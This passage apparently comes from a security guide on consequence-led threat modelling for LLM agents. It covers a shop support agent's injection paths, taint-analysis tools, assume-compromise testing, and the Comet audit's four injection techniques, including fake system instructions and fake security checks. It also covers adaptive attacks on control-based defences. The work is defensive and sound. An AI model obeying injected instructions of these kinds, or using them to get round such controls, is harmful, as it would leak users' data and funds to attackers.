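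So the shop instead limits which orders the model can see. Customers must log in to open a ticket, and the order search takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, and returns only that customer's orders. The shop also removes the email tool's address field, so the tool can reply only to the address on the customer's account. People who can't log in have to wait for a member of staff.

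Letting the agent change accounts would undermine the email restriction. An attacker could put their own email address on a stranger's account, request a password reset and buy things with the saved card. At one change per ticket, this could happen to 600 accounts a night. The system prompt tells the agent to ask for an order number, but this is no protection because a hijacked agent can look one up or skip the question. The shop therefore limits changes to the logged-in customer's account. Before changing an email address, its code sends a confirmation link to the old address and waits for someone to click it. The shop also keeps the old details for 30 days.

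After these changes, the team repeats the trace and finds another gap. Buyers can attach a gift message to an order, and the agent reads it when the recipient asks about the gift. An attacker could write a message that makes the agent include a scam link in its reply, which would come from the shop's own address. The agent rarely needs to read gift messages, so the shop removes them from the search results.

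| | Refunds | Customer data | Account takeover | Scam replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Tickets from anyone | Tickets from anyone | Tickets from anyone | Gift messages from any buyer |
| Attack path | Ticket, refund tool | Ticket, order search, email to the attacker | Ticket, new email address, password reset | Gift message, question about the gift, agent's reply |
| Worst consequence | Fraudulent refunds | A permanent leak of customers' details | Purchases with customers' saved cards | Customers trust a scam sent by the shop |
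| Existing control | £200 limit in code, instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the prompt | One change per ticket in code, instruction in the prompt | None |
| Does it hold? | The limit does, the instruction doesn't | No | The limit does, the instruction doesn't | No |
| Remaining loss | £120,000 a night | The orders of 200,000 customers | 600 accounts a night | A scam message to anyone who asks about a gift |
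| Fix | £2,000 cap over any 24 hours, with an alert | Search and email tied to the customer's login | Changes tied to the login, confirmation by the old address | Gift messages removed from search results |
| Owner | Head of payments | Data protection officer | Head of customer accounts | Head of customer support |
| Test | Request an eleventh £200 refund within 24 hours | Log in as one test customer and request another's order | Change a test address without clicking the link | Search for a test order and look for its gift message |
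| Left after the fix | £2,000 a day, and delays to genuine refunds | The attacker's own orders | Accounts whose owner's mailbox the attacker controls | Other text from buyers, such as their names |

The tests send requests straight to the tools. If the team asked the agent to break the rules and the model refused, the refusal could hide a missing limit.

### Fix, accept or drop the use

The owner now has to decide what to do about the remaining gaps. If a control that works is available and costs less than the harm it prevents, the shop should fix the gap. It can accept a loss that it can measure, afford and recover from, provided the person who accepts it is responsible for the budget or the customers affected. The head of payments could reasonably accept a loss of £2,000 a day, with a date to review the decision. A developer who only built the refund tool shouldn't accept it on the company's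 behalf.

A low attack success rate can support a decision to accept a loss, as with the £20 refunds above. But a limit like the shop's daily cap is easy to write, and it will still work if the attacker improves or the shop switches to a weaker model.

If the loss would be unacceptable and no available control would reliably prevent it, the shop should drop that use of the agent, but it can keep the agent for other tasks. For example, if the shop couldn't require customers to log in, the agent could still answer general questions about delivery times while staff handled anything that involved an order. An ordinary web page that shows logged-in customers their latest order would also remove many of the tickets without a language model.

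The government agencies set a stricter limit than many companies would. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The original support agent would not meet that standard, but a team could use the gap records to argue that the restricted one does.

### How the list fits official guidance

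CISA (2026), the American cyber agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May and listed comprehensive threat modelling among its main recommendations. The guidance recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which corresponds to the ranking, and name who is accountable for the risk, which corresponds to the owner field. It also recommends granting only the least privilege a task requires, limiting how fast an agent can use resources, and having ways to return a system to a known good state.

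The guidance recommends dozens of practices, and they differ in how well they would withstand a hijacked model. The same heading includes an explicit list of things the agent must not do, hard limits enforced by the interfaces the agent calls, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. All three may be worth having, but a team that adopted only the list and considered the risk covered would have a control gap, because the list may be only another instruction to the model.

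The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published on 3 June, makes that distinction explicitly. It adds that deterministic controls alone may restrict an agent too much, so it recommends combining them with classifiers. It also divides responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, and users. This matters for the owner field because a shop that rents an agent can reduce the agent's permissions but can't retrain its model. If a fix depends on the agent's supplier, the shop still needs someone of its own to decide whether to use the agent in the meantime.

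The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate versions for single agents and for teams of agents. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By then, NIST had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but neither version for agents. For now, organisations that have to report against the catalogue must match their gaps to its general controls themselves.

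## Checking the threat model with program analysis and attack tests

By now the team has a list of attack paths and a control for each gap it decided to fix. The analysts may still have missed a path, or a control may not work. The fifth step of the method looks for both kinds of mistake. No single check covers both, because attacking a known path rarely reveals an unknown one, and a complete map of the paths won't reveal a bug in the code that enforces a refund limit.

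A team can look for missed paths with software that analyzes an agent's code or logs and lists paths from sources to sinks. The team needs to examine any path that isn't in its own trace. It also has to try to get past the controls to find out whether they work.

### Following data through an agent's code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One common form is taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the mark through the code. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool that does this for agents written in Python, in four stages:

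1. It marks the sources, including the inputs to each function, data from web requests and the replies from a model.
2. It builds a graph of how values pass from one variable to the next.
3. It looks for code that makes a value safer, such as a function that stops the command line from reading a file name as a command.
4. It searches the graph for a route from a marked value to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database.

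Each finding gets a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 for a function that the agent can call as a tool and 0.55 for other functions. If the third stage finds a safeguard, the analysis tool multiplies the score by 0.2, so a protected function that the agent can call would score 0.18. The tracking works within one function at a time, so it can lose track of a value that passes through several functions.

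Taint tracking works less well when the data passes through a language model. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three reasons:

- **The model rewrites the data.** In one scenario, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but in polished language. The report describes the patient's cancer treatment without copying a sentence from the note, so a search for matching text finds nothing.
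- **The data influences only a choice.** An email posing as a company policy makes an agent forward customers' messages. The forwarded messages contain none of the email's text.
- **The data waits in memory.** An agent saves a note from a document on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday. Thursday's log doesn't mention the document.

A hand trace avoids these problems by assuming that everything in the context can influence everything the model writes. Software that makes the same assumption produces many false alarms, so researchers have tried to make the analysis more precise. The table compares the tools AgentSecGraph (from *Beyond Predefined Sinks*), PRISM (from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*) and NeuroTaint (from Cai and colleagues).

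| | AgentSecGraph | PRISM | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Source code | Source code, prompts and the model's replies | Logs of an agent's runs, and a list of its sources and sinks |
| Produces | A graph for each sensitive operation, with what may influence it and what may guard it | A yes or no for whether an input to a prompt can reach a dangerous operation | A path from source to sink for each flow it detects |
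| Tested on | 67 code repositories | 353 pairs of an input and an operation | 400 scenarios |
| Share of real flows found | Not measured | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | Not measured | 72.5% | 92.1% |

### AgentSecGraph

AgentSecGraph starts from the sensitive operations and works backwards. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* illustrates why with three tools that all run a command. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second overwrites the agent's input with a fixed value before running it, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that only looks for commands would report all three the same way.

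In October 2026, AgentSecGraph scanned 37,542 source files in under 51 minutes on a laptop and listed 23,866 sensitive operations, an average of 367 per repository that had any. It found an input that might influence the operation for 41% of these and a possible safeguard for 13%. These results are leads that need investigation before they can be called vulnerabilities. The study also reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviours, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and 20 had protections that seemed adequate under the conditions tested.

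An analyst could start with the operations that have an influencing input and no visible safeguard, but it would be a mistake to rule out the rest. AgentSecGraph found an influencing input for 84% of the operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. Models often choose an agent's browser actions, so the 2% figure probably reflects the limits of the analysis, which follows values only locally and supports TypeScript and JavaScript less well than Python. AgentSecGraph also found no information about privileges in any of the repositories, so the analyst still has to work out how much damage each operation could do.

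### PRISM

PRISM tries to describe what a model does with each input, using 25 labels for how the reply relates to it, such as "copied word for word", "summarised", "reduced to yes or no" and "ignored". The labels are based on a study of 8,119 inputs to real prompts and the replies they produced. Three language models assign the labels by majority vote. If every label on an input means that its content doesn't reach the reply, PRISM reports no flow. Otherwise, a model reads the surrounding code to check whether the reply reaches the dangerous operation.

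Of the 353 pairs in the test, 110 were real flows and 243 were not. PRISM's percentages imply that it missed seven real flows and raised 39 false alarms, but the paper's error analysis gives 17 of each. By either count, PRISM did much better than four language models that read the same code without the labels. The best of those models found 68% of the real flows.

The labels can also help an analyst decide where to look first. Seven of the eight pairs in which the model turned an input into shell commands were real flows, as were 52 of the 61 in which it turned one into program code. None of the 11 pairs labelled as general summaries were real flows.

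PRISM's labels describe what a model did with a particular input, but threat modelling depends on what an attacker could make the model do. PRISM correctly classified six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, both before and after the developers fixed them. In one case, it counted the flow as blocked after the fix because the model refused the attacker's request. Analysts who assume the model will obey the attacker should keep that path on their list. PRISM is therefore better for finding paths the analysts overlooked than for removing ones they found.

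### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint analyses the log after an agent has finished. For each sensitive action, it looks for direct evidence that the action used text from an untrusted source: first a unique marker that it had attached to the source, then shared wording, then similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have done the same thing if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves its records alongside the agent's memory, so it can connect a document to a report produced days later.

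In the test, half of the 400 scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an information-flow system designed to block such flows while an agent runs, missed 92 and raised 106. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three problems that NeuroTaint addresses, so the test probably favours NeuroTaint.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where real flows are rarer. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a real flow and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 94 of them and raise 792 false alarms. A second check could help. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint flagged and dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed some real flows, which lowered the share of real flows detected to 89.5%.

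A log shows only the paths that runs have taken. NeuroTaint also depends on a list of sources and sinks. In the shop example, the analysts at first overlooked gift messages as an input, and NeuroTaint would miss them too if it used the same list. Someone still has to check the inventory against the code that assembles the context.

Some harmful paths are loops rather than flows from a source to a sink. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that searches agents' code for loops that could repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective limit. The insurance assistant that ran up a large bill by looking up old claims one at a time is closer to this pattern.

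### Attacking the agent or replacing its model

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) recommends distinguishing three events in a security test: the model attempts a risky action, the system carries it out, and the harm occurs. If *a* is the share of attacks in which the model attempts the action, and *c* is the share of those attempts that get past the controls and do harm, the attack success rate is

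*a* × *c*.

A test that attacks the whole agent measures only the product. If the model ignores every injection, *a* and the product are both 0, even if the controls would have allowed any action.

A test can instead replace the model with a script that issues the harmful call. This sets *a* to 1, so the test measures *c*. The tests in the shop's gap records work this way.

Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, called this approach "Assume-Compromise Evaluation". Fokou had first tried the other kind of test, attacking agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without a system that checks each tool call. No attack succeeded in any configuration, so the results couldn't show whether the checks had any effect. In a brief manual test, a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed the harmful actions.

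Fokou then sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks. This exposed missing rules for files containing passwords and keys, for system files, and for the agent's own configuration. After Fokou filled these gaps and added 17 patterns for recognising dangerous commands, the checks blocked 277 of the 280 calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280, but also 18 of the legitimate calls. The 277 figure is not a good estimate of how the checks would handle new attacks, because Fokou revised the rules after seeing which calls got through. A language model made about a quarter of the decisions, including the three wrong ones, so the checks weren't fully deterministic.

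A script tests only the calls that somebody thought of. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether an agent's rules allow any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien uses a language model to write these rules for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the rules can require it to read the transactions before paying, and to pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

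The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the agent and could fool any later check that relied on a language model. For each attack, they first checked whether the rules prohibited a tool the attacker needed. If not, they replayed a known attack, if one was available, and used another agent to search for a harmful sequence that the rules allowed. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

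| Benchmark | Attacks tested | Blocked by a list of allowed tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the researchers chose attacks that used the same tools as the task, so a list of allowed tools does little to stop them. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien on either benchmark changed the meaning of something the agent wrote, such as turning a job candidate's rejection into a recommendation to hire. A fixed rule can require the agent to write to the right file, but it can't easily check whether the contents are true. The analysis also found ordinary mistakes, including a rule that misspelled a parameter's name and so left the real parameter unrestricted.

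Attacking the whole agent is still worthwhile because it tests what the script leaves out, including the model's training, any filters on incoming text, and the software that displays the answer. A person exploring the agent may also find a path that isn't in the trace. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) lists human testing among the methods that have produced effective injections against leading models.

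### An adaptive attack on a control outside the model

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against defences that mostly try to recognise or resist hostile text. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that nobody had put defences outside the model through a similar standard test. These defences, which they call out-of-band, let the model read any text but check its actions in separate code. Their designers had mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks.

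The researchers tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can change them after seeing a tool's results. In the adaptive attack, the researchers tried to get that model to change the rules to allow a harmful action by describing the action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

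The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
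| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the defence would withstand a skilled attacker. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one may just be a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that presenting the action as routine also made the agent less likely to perform it. They tried only one handwritten attack, and none that used only actions the rules already allowed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this kind of defence.

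Protecting the agent with Progent reduced the share of tasks it completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

*INFUSE* (2026) reported a less favourable result in October. Its researchers adapted ideas from CaMeL and Progent for agents that run shell commands, and tested both versions on five models. Neither measurably improved security, although the researchers caution that this may not apply to the original systems. This may be because a shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write rules for. Tiffany and colleagues raise the same problem with tools that run arbitrary Python code, and they removed one such tool from their tests.

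Narrower checks have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that kept revising its attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But checking an answer for secrets is much simpler than deciding whether an agent's next action is legitimate.

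### The Comet audit

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

The auditors began with a threat model that divided the system into two trust zones. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at how the assistant's tools moved data between the zones. The assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browsing history, so an attacker who influenced it might use the sites where the user was logged in.

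This gave the auditors a specific path to test. The user asks the assistant to summarise a page that belongs to the attacker. The page directs the assistant to another address, which redirects to Gmail. Because the user is logged in, the assistant can read their email, and the page's instructions get it to send the contents to the attacker's server. The auditors made this work with four techniques, often in combination:

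| Technique | How it influenced the assistant |
|---|---|
| Summarisation instructions | The page gave directions for summarising it, and the assistant followed them |
| Fake security mechanism | The page presented the harmful steps as a check that the assistant had to pass |
| Fake system instructions | Text on the page looked as though it came from the assistant's operator |
| Fake user request | Text on the page looked like a message from the user |

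Trail of Bits doesn't report how often each technique worked. For the threat model, it matters more that every exploit needed the assistant to read Gmail through the user's login and send text to an outside site. Training the assistant to recognise fake security checks would stop one of the four techniques, while running it without the user's Gmail login would stop all four from reaching the email, along with any that the auditors didn't think of. A scripted test could check this restriction by trying to open Gmail with the assistant's tools.

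The auditors made five recommendations:

1. Build a threat model before deployment, with a map of trust boundaries and data flows.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and outside content separate, with different rules for each.
3. Attack the system regularly, using a growing library of injection techniques.
4. Give the agent only the permissions it needs, and check what it can actually reach.
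5. Validate and monitor what the agent reads, as with any other untrusted input.

Once the model is obeying an attacker, the fourth recommendation does the most to limit the damage.

### What a failed attack proves

One of the Comet exploits contained a fake system warning with several accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have concluded that the assistant could resist this kind of attack.

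An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the control being tested. In Narisetty and colleagues' workspace tests, the success rate was zero even without Progent, so the tests could not show whether Progent blocks attacks in that setting. They found that the injected text did reach the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question, and that the agent could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when asked directly.

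A team can learn more from a failed attack by checking four things in order:

1. Did the attacker's text enter the context?
2. Could the agent perform the harmful action if its user asked for it?
3. Did the model attempt the action?
4. Which control stopped it?

The attack counts as evidence for a control only if the team reaches the fourth question and can name that control. Repeating the attack in a test environment with the control switched off also helps, because if the attack still fails, it wasn't testing the control.

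Some invented numbers show how little one failure may prove. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a control has a flaw, and an attack on the whole agent would expose such a flaw 20% of the time. If the attack fails, the chance of a flaw falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

One successful attack proves that a path is open, but failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose a path has a 50% chance of being open, and an injected instruction would succeed 20% of the time if it were. One failed attack lowers the chance that the path is open to about 44%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 10%, but ten rewordings of the same trick might leave it close to 44%. If a scripted call would expose an open path 95% of the time, a single blocked call would lower the chance from 50% to about 5%.

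### When to repeat the analysis

A threat model describes the agent as it was when the team drew it up. Later changes to the agent can affect the whole analysis or only one step.

| Change | What the team should redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Add what it returns to the inventory, and trace again from every untrusted input that shares a session with it |
| A new permission or credential | Trace again from every input the agent reads, and update the ranking |
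| A new input, or an old one that more people can write to | Trace from that input, including anything the agent saves after reading it |
| A new prompt | Check which text now enters the context, and rerun any analysis of what the model does with it |
| A new model | Repeat the attacks on the whole agent, and review every loss that someone accepted because attacks rarely succeeded |

A new prompt is on the list because a model can handle the same input differently when the prompt changes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* assigns labels separately for each place where a program calls a model, so a label from the old prompt may no longer apply.

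Switching to a new model doesn't change the trace, which already assumes that the model obeys the attacker. But it can weaken any control that relies on the model, such as a system in which the model writes the rules. Adding a tool that runs code to a previously narrow agent does call for a complete new trace, because the tool may add hundreds of possible actions even if the attack success rate stays the same.

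Teams often make such changes without thinking of them as security decisions. A static analyser can help by listing the sensitive operations in each version of the code, so that a new operation or a missing safeguard prompts a review. The team should use the same version of the analyser for both lists. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* reports that an updated scanner found 508 operations in five unchanged repositories where an earlier one had found 531.

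Scripted tests don't need a model, so a team can run them automatically whenever the code changes. Attacks on the whole agent take more time and money, and their results can vary from run to run, so it makes sense to run them only for major releases and new models, and to add a scripted test for every harmful call they produce.

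## What the method finds and misses compared with other methods

A team can test everything in its threat model and still miss a threat that another method would have found. Most other methods start from categories of threat, and the analyst checks each part of the system for each category. The best-known set of categories is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. According to *TRACE* (2026), each letter stands for the violation of a security property, such as confidentiality.

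In STRIDE, the analyst first draws a data-flow diagram of the system's processes and data stores, the outside people and services it deals with, and the data that moves between them. The analyst then examines each element of the diagram in one variant of the method, or each interaction in another, such as a customer sending a message to a program.

### One email, two kinds of analysis

Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, searches the company's files, and answers in a chat window that loads images automatically. The table applies STRIDE to one interaction, in which a stranger's email reaches the assistant.

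| Category | Property it violates | What the analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The stranger can pose as a colleague |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone can alter the message on its way |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation, or proof of who did what | The assistant keeps no record of the messages it has read |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone can read the message on its way |
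| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long messages can stop the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The stranger can use the assistant to do something they have no permission to do |

With the consequence-led method, the analyst assumes the assistant obeys the email and works out what it could then do. It could search the files for salaries and put them in the web address of an image on the stranger's server. The chat window would send the salaries to that server when it tried to load the image. The analyst has found a specific path and can block it by stopping the window from loading outside images.

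The first five findings in the table don't lead to that path. The sixth could, but only if the analyst knows that a model may treat an email as a command and then checks what the assistant can access. But an analyst who looked only for the worst action might not notice the missing records or the flood of messages.

STRIDE can classify the salary leak once somebody has found it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites a catalogue of 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol that places every one in a STRIDE category, but notes that STRIDE doesn't naturally cover attacks on a model's reasoning. The categories are therefore more useful for sorting these threats than for finding them.

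Checking each part separately can also make a vulnerable system look safe. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a STRIDE review of a company's assistant. The mailbox requires a login, the search component filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the system prompt, and the tools check permissions. Every part passes, but an attack like EchoLeak could still succeed because it uses each part as intended. Schneider argues that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would expose the problem, but the analyst would have to find the path first.

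The diagram can also hide attack paths. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* treated data flows within a single trust boundary as secure in its STRIDE analysis. An analyst who assumes this could miss an attack in which one internal agent copies a customer's instruction to the staff wiki and another agent reads it there.

### Versions of STRIDE for AI

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines the STRIDE categories. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.) Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure the recovery of training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege getting a model to ignore its safety training. These threats are real, but the new definitions direct the analyst's attention to the model and away from its tools. Information disclosure, for example, no longer covers an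 assistant that emails personnel files to a stranger, because the attacker hasn't recovered any training data.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used their version to assess a test chatbot that read customers' emails, and identified indirect injection as a likely threat. They ran 50 attacks three times each, and 80% succeeded. After they removed formatting from retrieved text and marked the emails as data, 15% succeeded. They halved the likelihood score, which lowered the risk score from 20 to 10 out of 25. With the consequence-led method, the gap would remain open, because neither change limits what a hijacked model can do. Adaptive attackers easily beat similar markers in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

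*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. Its software uses several models to read a diagram of the system and another model to combine the results. The diagram-reading models were trained on about 1,200 synthetic examples. The evaluation consists of training curves and sample outputs, so it doesn't show how many real threats the software finds or how it compares with a human analyst. In one sample, a trained model reported a risk of unsafe tool calls in the part of the system that runs tools, but an analyst would still have to work out which tool could harm whom.

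### The OWASP lists

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks that teams can use as checklists. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), one covers language models as components of an application, and the other covers models that act through tools. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced the second list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). It includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and insecure messages between agents. Most entries come with a real incident, so a team can use the list to learn about threats it has never encountered.

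OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its language-model list, is close to the consequence-led method. It covers damaging actions that follow from a model's output, whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused them, and attributes them to unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too little supervision. In its example, an assistant only needs to read email to summarise it, but its plugin can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant forward private mail to an attacker. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read, using a login that permits only reading, or having a person press "send". An analyst doing a full trace would also check whether the summary can load outside images.

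Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. Coker reported that OWASP also now recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. This is also the central assumption of the consequence-led method, but a team using the list still has to work out what an attacker could make its own agent do.

### Schneider's scenario-driven approach

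Schneider combines the two kinds of analysis in eight steps, which fall into three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The team maps the agent onto five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. It lists the ways in and follows realistic attacks from one zone to the next.
2. **Formalisation.** The team draws the most serious attacks as trees, labels each step with an OWASP category, and looks up matching requirements in AIUC-1, a security standard for agents that outside auditors check.
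3. **Validation.** The team imagines each control failing, checks every type of session for the lethal trifecta, and uses MAESTRO, a seven-layer model of agent systems, to look for parts it has overlooked.

Each tree starts from a goal that names the attacker, what they want and the harm that would follow. In one example, a malicious tool developer wants a programmer's agent to hand over its credentials so the developer can publish harmful code under the programmer's name. The tree shows which steps the attacker must take and which are alternatives.

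The consequence-led part is following an attack to its harm, and the categories help the team choose controls and notice omissions. But a workshop covers only the attacks its participants think of, so it could miss an obscure step like the Teams service in EchoLeak. A full trace covers everything the tools allow, though a workshop may be quicker for a large system.

Schneider also warns against relying on the AIUC-1 audit standard alone. As of July 2026, it did not require a way to shut down a hijacked agent, so a company could pass an audit without one. Schneider sells assessments based on this approach, presents it as an addition to traditional threat modelling, and gives no measurements of how many threats it finds.

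### Three methods on one company's system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three published methods on a real system, a small or medium-sized company's software that reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. The system had 10 processes, three of which used language models, and 27 data flows.

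The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn identifies attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is software that builds attack graphs using databases of known AI threats. The researchers matched each method's findings to the categories in OWASP's 2025 list, leaving out vector and embedding weaknesses because they didn't apply to this system.

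| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
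| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption, including denial of service | Found | Found | Found |

The STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection in a system that reads email from outsiders. None of the methods identified excessive agency, so a team using any of them could have finished without considering whether the software had more access than it needed.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including one about the effort regular use would take. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that a team can learn about a threat it hadn't considered from a list of categories. The developers also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system.

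This is useful evidence, but it comes from one system, and the developers rated methods they hadn't used. The researchers had to decide which findings matched which categories. They selected the methods from a literature search in June 2025, so the study doesn't cover newer ones such as ASTRIDE. A method got the same credit for a vague warning about injection as it would have for showing how an email could expose a particular customer's records.

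The study didn't test the consequence-led method. That method assumes an injection succeeds and traces what the agent could then do, which is largely a search for excessive agency. An analyst using it would therefore probably have covered both prompt injection and excessive agency, but could easily have missed the denial of service that all three methods found.

Other studies show how much a coverage score depends on the list of threats used. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic guidance ranked first, giving at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of them. Only seven threats were in the injection category, so a framework that omitted that category could still cover 186 of the 193, or about 96%. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested a protocol for payments by agents with STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply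 STRIDE, a set of threat categories that predates AI agents. The tool fully or partly identified 32 of 48 threats, even though the researchers had built their list with MAESTRO, a rival framework.

### What the consequence-led method misses

The method traces an attacker's text to a harmful action by the agent, so it misses harms that don't involve such an action or an attacker.

An analyst who looks only at tools will miss the harm that a false answer can do by itself. OWASP's data suggest that many practitioners underestimate this problem. Its 2026 ranking was weighted three quarters on a vote and one quarter on a collection of 7,714 incidents. According to Invicti, misinformation came near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. Prompt injection won the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams working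 hard to prevent injections, though it could also mean that injections do less harm than practitioners fear.

The misinformation count includes models' ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often attackers cause false answers. Controls on the agent's tools help only if a false answer leads the agent to act. A refund cap limits the loss if the agent accepts a false complaint, but it can't protect someone who follows bad medical advice. Microsoft advises teams to list users' safety and their trust in the system's answers among the assets to protect, which would make the threat of false answers harder to overlook.

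**Slow manipulation.** An attacker may prefer many small effects to one large one. In the shop example, an attacker who took £1,900 a day would stay under the £2,000 cap, never trigger the alert, and collect

£1,900 × 365 = £693,500

in a year. The cap limits the daily loss, but the shop also needs to check a sample of refunds or compare monthly totals. Some decisions have no obvious number to cap. An agent that shortlists job applicants could favour one university slightly for months, and every shortlist would look reasonable.

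**Supply-chain compromise.** The method assumes that the attacker controls the model but that ordinary code still works. If someone tampers with a payment tool, a spending limit enforced by the tool itself may fail, though one enforced by the bank would still hold. Schneider recommends recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each tool's description when the team approves it, so that any later change triggers a new review. The tool's developer can still change what the tool does without changing its description, so the tool also needs restricted credentials and network access.

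An attacker can cause a denial of service by overloading an agent, without getting it to obey any instructions. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) attacked a network-monitoring agent by replaying old traffic and tampering with its historical log. The agent's updates slowed and its computing load rose. Spending caps and rate limits, which a team may already have added for other reasons, prevent such an attack from running up a large bill, but the attacker can still make the agent unavailable by using up the allowance.

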